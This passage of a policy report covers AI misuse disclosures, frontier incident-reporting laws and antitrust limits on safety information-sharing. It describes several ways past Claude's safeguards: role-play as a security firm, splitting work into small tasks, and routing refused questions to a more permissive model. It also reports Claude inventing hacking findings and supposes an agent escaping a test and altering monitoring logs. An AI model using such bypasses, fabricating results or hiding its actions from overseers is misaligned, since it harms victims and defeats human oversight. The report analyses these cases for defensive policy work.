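Microsoft covers AI misuse in its general security research rather than in a comparable series. That research usually includes indicators and advice on searching for them, since many of its readers run Microsoft's security products.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | February 2024 | March 2025 | January 2025 | February 2024, with OpenAI |
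| Frequency | Every month or two since June 2026 | Three in 2025, one large edition in 2026 | Every two to four months | No fixed series |
| Recent 2026 edition | 8 October, on Russian and Iranian campaigns | 10 September, on seven kinds of harm | By September, on increasingly autonomous attacks | July, on theft through hotel WiFi |
| Indicators | Names sites and channels; no separate list on 25 August | Lists for many cases | For some malware | Usually |
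| Confidence | Phrases such as "very likely" | High, medium or low in some cases | Stated for some attributions | Stated for some attributions |
| Number of accounts | Not given in August or October | Given in some cases | Rarely | Varies |

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far a campaign spread, but they apply it slightly differently. OpenAI put the fake institute at the low end of Category Three, which it described as activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three too, although it found no evidence that the content had spread beyond the accounts that posted it. Ranking campaigns from both companies' reports by score would therefore mix two standards.

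### The GTG-1002 report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on organisations with little human help. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it has caught misusing AI. The report has drawn more attention and more objections than any other misuse report.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. It told Claude that it was a security firm testing its clients' defences, and it split the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic's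 *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. It also reports that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The public report came about eight weeks after detection, which is defensible if the police or the victims need time. But the report gave no dates for individual notifications, so outsiders can't judge whether the victims heard early enough to limit the damage.

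Outside security researchers objected mainly that the report left out indicators of compromise, which reports on state-backed hacking groups normally include. Without them, other defenders could not search their own networks for the same attackers. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, argued that existing defences would probably catch the attack anyway, because the group relied largely on freely available hacking tools. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that other users could not.

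The 80 to 90% figure was another weak point. If it counts individual actions, a model that runs thousands of automatic scans will account for a very high share of them even when a person made every important decision. Without the method or the underlying records, nobody outside Anthropic can judge how significant the figure is.

The critics were right about the indicators, and that flaw alone made the report not very useful to defenders. But the flaw doesn't show that the attack was invented. Anthropic had little reason to advertise that hackers had fooled its model, and it included unflattering details about how Claude behaved. However, a company that sells AI for cyber defence benefits when people believe that AI attacks have become formidable.

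Anthropic almost immediately corrected its claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, changing it to thousands of requests, often several per second. It responded more fully in its September 2026 report, which gives indicators for many of its cyber cases. Anthropic also argued there that an attack's autonomy and its harm are separate matters, since a human had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The report's tone is more measured than Anthropic's was in 2025, but it still gives outsiders no way to check the original percentage.

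The attribution became more cautious too. The law firm's summary described GTG-1002 as a Chinese state-sponsored group. By September 2026, Anthropic was referring to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the group as likely linked to China. Its entry helps security teams discuss the attack in shared terms, but it is not independent confirmation, because the evidence is Anthropic's.

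### Attackers who use several companies' models

A report is most useful to a rival when the same attacker is also using the rival's model, which happens fairly often. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) covered people apparently from China who had used, or tried to use, both OpenAI's models and another US company's. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that people likely based in Russia, whom it had caught before, were using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video models.

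In the dating app case, the studio used models from different companies, and each company saw only its own part of the operation. Claude held the conversations, about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Another company's small model suggested replies for the people the studio had hired to make video calls, and an image model made the profile pictures. Anthropic noted that no single conversation revealed the fraud, and the companies that supplied the other models probably saw even less evidence of it.

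The virology platform shows why refusal by one company is not enough. Its developer built a way to use a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Before releasing an update, the developer ran a test that failed if a sensitive question reached Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities, but it has not said what the other companies did. If they didn't act, the platform's users lost very little when Anthropic tightened its filters.

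The clearest case of one developer's warning leading another to act involved social media posts about Kenyan politics. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing batches of exactly 50 posts that praised a government minister or attacked the opposition, all written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. It removed the account and the organisation behind it. The campaign had reached almost nobody.

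OpenAI sent that warning privately. Anthropic has not said whether the warning came through the FMF exchange or a direct contact, or how long it took to arrive. Partly for legal and privacy reasons, OpenAI's public reports often omit the account details another company would need to search its own records, so a private tip will usually be more useful to a rival.

Tips from people outside the AI companies have also led to action. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian paramilitaries, told Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic confirmed their findings and removed the account.

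The effect of publication alone is harder to see, because a company that finds an attacker by using a published indicator has no reason to announce it. Some reports do spread quickly. Thailand's cybersecurity agency passed on the findings of Google's 12 February 2026 report the next day, in ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026). This informed readers whom a private exchange between American companies would never reach about attackers' methods, but it doesn't show that any of them stopped an attack.

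Publication also lets defenders combine incomplete accounts from different companies. In July 2026 Microsoft described how hackers used hotel WiFi to infect guests' devices, a method it called CaptiveCrunch. In September Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking group had used the same method, and described how the group had used AI to plan and run its wider operations. Neither company has said whether the other's information helped it catch the hackers.

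### What a usable report contains

A misuse report should include more than an account of what happened, so that an analyst at another company can search that company's records on the day the report comes out and know how much to trust a match.

Developers should share indicators as text that software can read, with the dates they saw them in use. Most of the lists in Anthropic's September report are images, so a security team has to copy them out by hand. The dating app list is text, but its server address dates from April, five months before publication. Criminals can rent a new address in minutes, so an old one may already belong to an innocent customer.

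AI may also be making indicators lose value faster. The Russian-speaking group in the hotel case used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it went undetected. A list of that group's files could be out of date before anyone downloaded it. Descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer. If a fraud relies on a fixed set of instructions or a recognisable order of steps, another developer can look for that pattern even after the operator has changed every account and server.

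A misuse report should state a confidence level for each important conclusion and the main reasons for it. For example, OpenAI noticed that two operations had shared some images, but wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that this was "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" between them. From this wording, other investigators can see that the lead is worth checking but that they shouldn't rely on it yet.

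Few misuse reports give all four of the dates that matter: when the activity began, when the developer noticed it, when the developer banned the accounts and when it told the victims. These dates show how long an attacker operated unseen, which is what another company most needs to know when deciding how far back to search.

Developers should also explain what their own safeguards missed, because rivals may have the same gap. Anthropic did this in September. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report but complied after further prompting, producing guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control". In another, it complied across many sessions. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who had more success after splitting the work into small tasks. Competitors can quickly test whether splitting tasks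 also gets past their own safeguards.

Some details should stay out of a public report. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries in its biology cases because it did not claim that the scientists intended harm and feared that naming them would put them in danger. A developer can still send the full details to the authorities and affected companies, and should say in its public report that it did.

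### Signs of selection and marketing

Developers choose which misuse cases to publish, and they usually choose unusual ones. Anthropic wrote that its September examples weren't typical misuse. These examples can therefore show that a kind of misuse is possible, but not how common it is. Counting the Chinese, Russian and Iranian cases would mainly show what Anthropic's investigators had looked for and considered worth reporting.

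Figures for a whole period help correct this. Anthropic also published a study of a set of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In its biology work, it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Knowing that most were ordinary makes the five alarming cases much easier to interpret. Neither the September report nor OpenAI's August report includes the number of investigations that found nothing or the number of accounts banned by mistake.

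Companies can publish counts of misuse when they want to. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for trying to copy its models, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. A month earlier it had not disclosed how many accounts were involved in the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. There may be good reasons why it published a figure for the misuse that costs it money but not for the campaigns.

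Claims that no misuse occurred need particular care. Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credited Mythos's safeguards. There may have been none, given that access to Mythos is limited. But investigators can only report what they can see, and the virology platform had used a service that kept no record of its users' conversations. Anthropic's statement would be more useful if it included an estimate of how much traffic the investigators could not examine.

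Readers should also notice when a report's conclusion suits the company's business or politics. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) exposed accounts, likely from China, that spread hostility to data centres, which OpenAI needs. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* pointed out that the campaign had achieved almost nothing. The operation may be genuine, but publicising it is convenient for OpenAI because it encourages readers to associate ordinary local opposition to data centres with a foreign government. Similarly, Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that developers could safely offer advanced biological abilities only to approved users, a policy it already favoured.

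Superlatives are a simpler warning sign. "First" and "most complex" usually refer only to what one company has caught, as when OpenAI called the Russian front in its October report the most complex it had disrupted in two and a half years. Newspapers tend to drop that qualification when they repeat the claim. A superlative should worry readers only when the evidence is missing, as in the GTG-1002 report, which had a headline number and a historic first but nothing that another defender could search for.

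## Reporting safety incidents to authorities

Reporting misuse is voluntary, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to notify an authority of the most serious events within hours or days. The European requirement took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the four laws require

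The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) that leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes true, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring.

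Only deception can count as a safety incident without causing any harm, and only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's earlier text in May, uses the same four definitions word for word. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law, but the final version, signed in March 2026, aligned some key definitions with it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

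Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The Act also defines serious incidents more broadly than those states do, since a single death is enough. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds fixed reporting deadlines and covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must show compliance another way.

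| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Critical safety incidents, with some key definitions aligned with California's | As in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
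| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
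| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality and publication | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly public reports by the new office | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | Officials must protect confidential information; no duty to publish summaries |
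| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

California's statute requires every frontier developer to report safety incidents, including a small company that trained a very large model. It limits only other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, to large developers, meaning those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Some summaries, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), wrongly limit the reporting duty to large developers as well.

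The deadlines also start at different points. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes New York's 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that one has happened. It was written before the final amendment, but if that wording still applies, a company that takes longer to decide gets more time. The Illinois rule is better because it doesn't reward a slow investigation.

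The American penalties are small for companies of this size. The California Legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing its bill. Illinois adopted New York's penalty scale (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A European fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover could reach $600 million. In the United States, the embarrassment of being caught hiding an incident is probably a stronger incentive to report than the fines.

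### An agent that breaks into another company

Suppose a developer is testing a new model's hacking ability on a practice network. Someone has connected the network to the internet by mistake, and the agent breaks into a logistics company's server and copies customer records. Nobody gets hurt, and repairs cost $200,000. The developer's staff discover the break-in on Monday 1 March 2027, when all four laws apply. (Agents did enter outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.)

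In California, the developer probably doesn't have to report this incident, because the agent did not touch any model weights, nobody was injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The statute mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight only as one way of causing catastrophic harm. The same is true in Illinois, and probably in New York.

The result could change if the agent had also hidden its actions, for example by altering the logs staff used to monitor it. The test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests shouldn't apply. The developer would still have to judge whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it reached that conclusion on the same Monday, its reports would be due in Illinois and New York by Thursday 4 March and in California by Tuesday 16 March.

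In Europe, the break-in alone may be enough to require a report. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, so the report should reach the AI Office by Saturday 6 March. Lawyers could argue about whether a $200,000 loss is serious, and about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts testing before a model goes on the market unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. The developer never intended to test in the real world, but its agent was operating there.

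The logistics company would probably have its own duty to tell customers about the stolen records, because every US state has a data breach law. Those notices wouldn't explain how an AI agent got out of a test, which the company may not know. A 2022 federal law is supposed to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents, but four years later officials had not settled which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank. The institute feared similar trouble defining "critical safety incident".

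Two weaker routes to the authorities remain. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so the victim could try to report the break-in that way, although the state has to review only reports from developers. Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The break-in might appear in that summary, which only officials with a specific need to know may read.

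In the three American states, the developer probably does not have to report an event that other developers would want to know about, since the same mistake could exist in their own test networks. The thresholds suit an emergency service, which needs to know about deaths and disasters, but they are much less suitable for learning from failures that did little harm.

### What happens to a report

None of the four laws requires the authority to warn other developers. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or suitable state agencies. Illinois has the same list, but tells officials to consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass anything on. Neither list includes rival companies. Article 55 doesn't require the AI Office to pass on what it learns.

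The yearly summaries are the main way that lessons from incidents are shared. California's first is due in January 2027, so the public doesn't yet know how many reports the law produced in its first year. The summary gives the governor and the legislature anonymised, combined information about the incidents. New York's new office will also publish yearly reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). In Illinois, the emergency agency can also include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so officials could choose to describe a flaw in useful detail.

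Incident summaries will be hard to anonymize with so few developers. If a summary describes a model that altered its logs, people in the industry will guess whose model it was. Officials who want to avoid that may publish little more than a count, and given the thresholds, the count may often be zero. Even a useful summary could reach engineers a year after the incident.

Only authorities can compare incident reports from different developers, because developers don't see their rivals' filings. But the laws don't require officials to look for patterns or to exchange reports with other states. A developer might report the same qualifying incident to four governments on different days, as its understanding changed, and each would have a slightly different account. The offices that receive these reports also have other main jobs. California's handles earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's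 is part of a financial regulator. An earlier version of New York's law gave the oversight role to the state attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

### How aviation returns lessons to the industry

American aviation has a reporting system for passing on safety lessons. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

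In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of near-misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send reports to NASA. At least two specialists read each one, and they may call the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form that identifies the reporter and remove any other identifying details. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. The de-identified reports go into a database that anyone can search, and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, describes typical cases for pilots.

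The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which is more effective than appealing to their sense of duty. Airlines must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, and the board investigates them and publishes its findings.

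AI developers could copy only part of NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents. A reader could easily identify the developer in a report, because only a handful work at the frontier, whereas NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands. A detailed account of a jailbreak might also help attackers, which an account of a pilot's mistake would not. But an engineer can often test a reported flaw on another AI model the same day, which is an advantage over aviation. Alerts like NASA's would suit these flaws better than a public database, because an alert goes only to the people who can fix the problem.

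The four AI laws resemble the accident board's side of this arrangement, without its published investigations. The United States has no AI equivalent of NASA's system, although the agencies' October 2026 request for voluntary near-miss reports could develop into one. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes the closest bill, which would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. Like NASA, NIST is not a regulator, so companies might talk to it more freely than to a state attorney general.

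### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on reporting frontier AI incidents. The bill that has attracted the most attention is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It starts from California's four kinds of incident but drops the requirement of death or injury, so any unauthorised access to weights or any loss of control would count.

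Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell the police about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, a much stronger deterrent than the state penalties.

This bill would probably cover the break-in at the logistics company. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, interprets "loss of control" as including any model that breaks out of its test environment. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the bill, had a recent escape of this kind in mind when she called for an end to keeping such incidents "behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that its agent was attacking what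 it had been told to attack, and that the failure lay in a network its staff had set up badly.

The bill would do less to improve how reported information is shared. Only officials with a specific need to know could read the reports, a rule the 9/11 Commission blamed for keeping warnings from being connected. State attorneys general could ask to receive them. From 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly summary that, like the states' summaries, combines and anonymises the reports. Developers would still have no right to be told about one another's incidents.

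The argument over the bill has mostly concerned state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about incident reporting, among other subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill would give developers one recipient and one deadline for incident reports, and would remove existing state duties. Illinois has prepared for a federal law differently, by letting its agency designate an equivalent federal rule. A developer that follows that rule counts as complying with the state's.

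On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill that would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The rewrite would also expand incident reporting, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The full text was still not public on 29 November.

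Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce this one. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the prospects of a version that leaves stronger state laws alone, though it would still need President Trump's signature. More states may also act. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies report incidents, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

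A less prominent bill would collect more information that other developers could learn from. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Republican US Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted in June, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that tries to escape oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems. It would also cover dangerous cyberattack or weapons capabilities, even if nobody has used them, and near-misses that only luck kept from becoming incidents.

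The developer in the logistics case would have until 8 March. It might claim the exception for behaviour that a test was designed to produce, but the exception doesn't apply if the model might behave similarly once released. Moran's bill would also limit the use of reports against the companies that file them, somewhat as in aviation. The department would have to inform congressional leaders within 30 days, or 48 hours in urgent cases. It could share reports with other agencies, but the bill doesn't provide for warning other developers.

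S. 5601 would require some companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any incident or development that poses an acute national security risk. The defence secretary would have to tell the armed services committees of both houses within seven days. The bill would apply where the contracts are worth at least $100 million in total and the company, or the developer of the model it uses, spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

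The bill also requires suppliers to report espionage, theft and sabotage affecting their models, and to update the Pentagon at least every 90 days. These provisions mainly concern attacks on a developer. If a developer's agent attacked someone else, the developer would have to give the 72-hour notice only if the risk to national security was acute. An attack on a logistics company is unlikely to meet that test unless the company served the armed forces. The bill would help the Pentagon judge its suppliers, but developers without a large defence contract would not have to report anything under it, and only the Pentagon and the two committees would receive the lessons.

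### The channel between the United States and China

After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, Axios reported. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel connects governments, so an American developer's warning could reach a Chinese developer through it only if the American developer told US officials and they decided to pass it on. Domestic reporting duties therefore limit what each government can share. Officials may also prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that their own intelligence agencies could use.

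## Staying within antitrust law

Antitrust law mainly concerns agreements among competitors, so a developer takes little antitrust risk when it reports an incident to a government agency. Warning a rival is riskier, which is why the Frontier Model Forum's members wanted legal protections in their agreement.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a baker who agrees to buy all her flour from one mill can't buy from another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in its analysis of proposals to slow AI development.

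Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements between two or more parties. An agreement need not be written down, and courts can infer one from what the companies told each other and did afterwards. A developer that holds back a model does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals later do the same, as long as each decided independently.

Under the per se rule, courts treat certain agreements as illegal without asking whether they did harm or why the companies made them. The rule covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or produce less. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the party suing to show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can respond by showing benefits, such as a better product, and the court asks whether a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.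 Plaintiffs rarely win under the rule of reason, so the choice of rule often decides the case.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also sue, and so can customers and rivals, who recover three times their losses if they win. An assurance from one of these parties doesn't bind the others, so a developer's lawyers have to consider them all.

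Safety arguments have usually failed in antitrust cases. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, which stopped clients from comparing prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap, hasty work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument. It held that the test under the rule of reason is whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The Court said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

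The Court was just as strict in 1990 with a group of Washington lawyers who defended poor people at public expense. They had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Better pay might well have improved their clients' defence, but the Court treated the boycott as illegal per se. Developers can still point to safety when explaining how an exchange of information improves their products, but they can't use it to excuse an agreement not to compete.

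### When an exchange of information becomes unlawful

Rivals may exchange some information. In another 1978 case, *United States v. United States Gypsum*, the Supreme Court noted that such exchanges can make markets work better, so courts normally judge them under the rule of reason. An exchange is unlawful if it weakens competition without enough benefit to outweigh the harm, or if it is used to carry out a hidden agreement on matters such as prices.

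Courts look closely at the type of information shared, and prices, costs, output, customers and future plans are the riskiest subjects. Current or future figures from a named company are riskier than old averages, and secret information is riskier than information customers can also see. Sharing is also riskier in a market with few sellers, because they can coordinate more easily. There are few frontier developers, so they have to be more careful than companies in a crowded market.

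Sending information through an intermediary doesn't remove the antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which guests accused Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. A federal appeals court revived the case in July 2026. The hotels allegedly gave the software current, nonpublic data on prices and occupancy, knowing their competitors did the same, and largely followed its recommendations. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in August 2025, although the allegations differed somewhat. These cases concern prices, which safety exchanges don't need to share, but a forum that passed commercial secrets between AI developers could face the same scrutiny.

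### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by their object or effect. A restriction by object resembles a per se violation because the European Commission does not have to prove harm. Exchanging intentions about future prices or output can be a restriction by object, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that a single meeting may be enough. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

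Article 101 also contains an exemption, which gives companies slightly more room than American law. It covers agreements that improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The companies must prove that they meet all four conditions. A developer could argue that a safer model is technical progress that benefits consumers, but it would be much harder to show that a joint delay was necessary. An American waiver would not bind the Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would still need to satisfy Article 101.

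In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), published in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology before the FMF existed, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield looked for tensions between competition law and proposed forms of cooperation among AI companies, such as auditing one another's systems. They thought careful design could often reduce these tensions.

### Sharing a jailbreak's signature

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. It sends five rivals a signature, meaning a pattern their filters can search for, such as an odd string of characters or a typical order of questions.

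Sharing the signature is very likely lawful. It contains no information about prices or plans, and each company still decides what to do with it. Customers get safer models, and no company gains a reason to compete less. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's Antitrust Division until late 2024, has argued that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

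The companies could still face an antitrust claim if the developer also names the customers who used the jailbreak and all six companies agree to refuse them service. That agreement would be a boycott. A court might find it reasonable, but the companies would have a serious case to defend. They can avoid this by sharing the evidence and leaving each recipient to decide whether to ban anyone.

The same distinction helps to explain why joint work on adversarial distillation has been limited. Meserole testified that FMF members had taken a conservative approach even to discussing how to identify it, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Identifying copiers mostly involves exchanging technical traces, but countering them together could involve agreeing on whom to serve or how widely to release a model, which is much closer to the agreements that Section 1 forbids.

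### Sharing an unreleased model's scores and launch date

Now suppose the developer's next model, still in testing, scores far above any public model on hacking tests. The developer tells its rivals about the model's hacking ability, gives them its scores on hacking and general tests, and says the model will launch on 10 March.

The warning about hacking has an obvious safety use, because the rivals can check whether their own next models have the same ability. The general scores are harder to justify, because they show how good a competing product will be. They also cover abilities that safety teams don't need to know about, such as how well the model writes marketing copy.

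The launch date is the riskiest item to share. A rival that knows a competing model won't launch until March can delay its own model, spend less on improving it or keep its prices up. This may weaken competition even without an agreement. If the rival then launches in the same week, a plaintiff will offer the disclosure as evidence of a secret agreement. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, but the developer would struggle to name a benefit of sharing the date, since a rival doesn't need it to test its own model.

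Government agencies and the companies that defend networks need the launch date so that they can prepare. They don't compete with the developer, so it can give the date to CAISI or UK AISI and send its rivals only a description of the capability. The rivals lose little by not knowing the date. An FMF member that shares information about a capability of concern before launch could do the same.

### Agreeing to delay a release

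Finally, suppose the warning alarms all six companies and they agree not to release a model with this hacking ability before June.

The six companies have agreed to limit output. Holland & Knight warns that a court would probably not accept any safety justification if it saw the deal as a naked restriction, meaning one that isn't part of a wider joint project. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the kind of argument the companies would be making, that competition to release models quickly endangers the public.

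The companies would have two better defences. One is that the delay is a minor part of a real joint project, for instance if they test one another's models and each waits for the tests to finish. The other is that they agreed on a safety standard for the product, not a release date. Courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason, because customers benefit from knowing that a product meets one. An agreement not to release before June is much harder to defend than an agreement not to release before testing for this ability, even if both cause the same delay.

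The prohibition can apply to agreements that most people would welcome. Schnabel and Crane, in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, write that several companies might be willing to let the government test a model for longer than the 30 days in the June executive order, but fear that a company acting alone would lose ground. If they agreed to do it together, they would also be agreeing to launch later.

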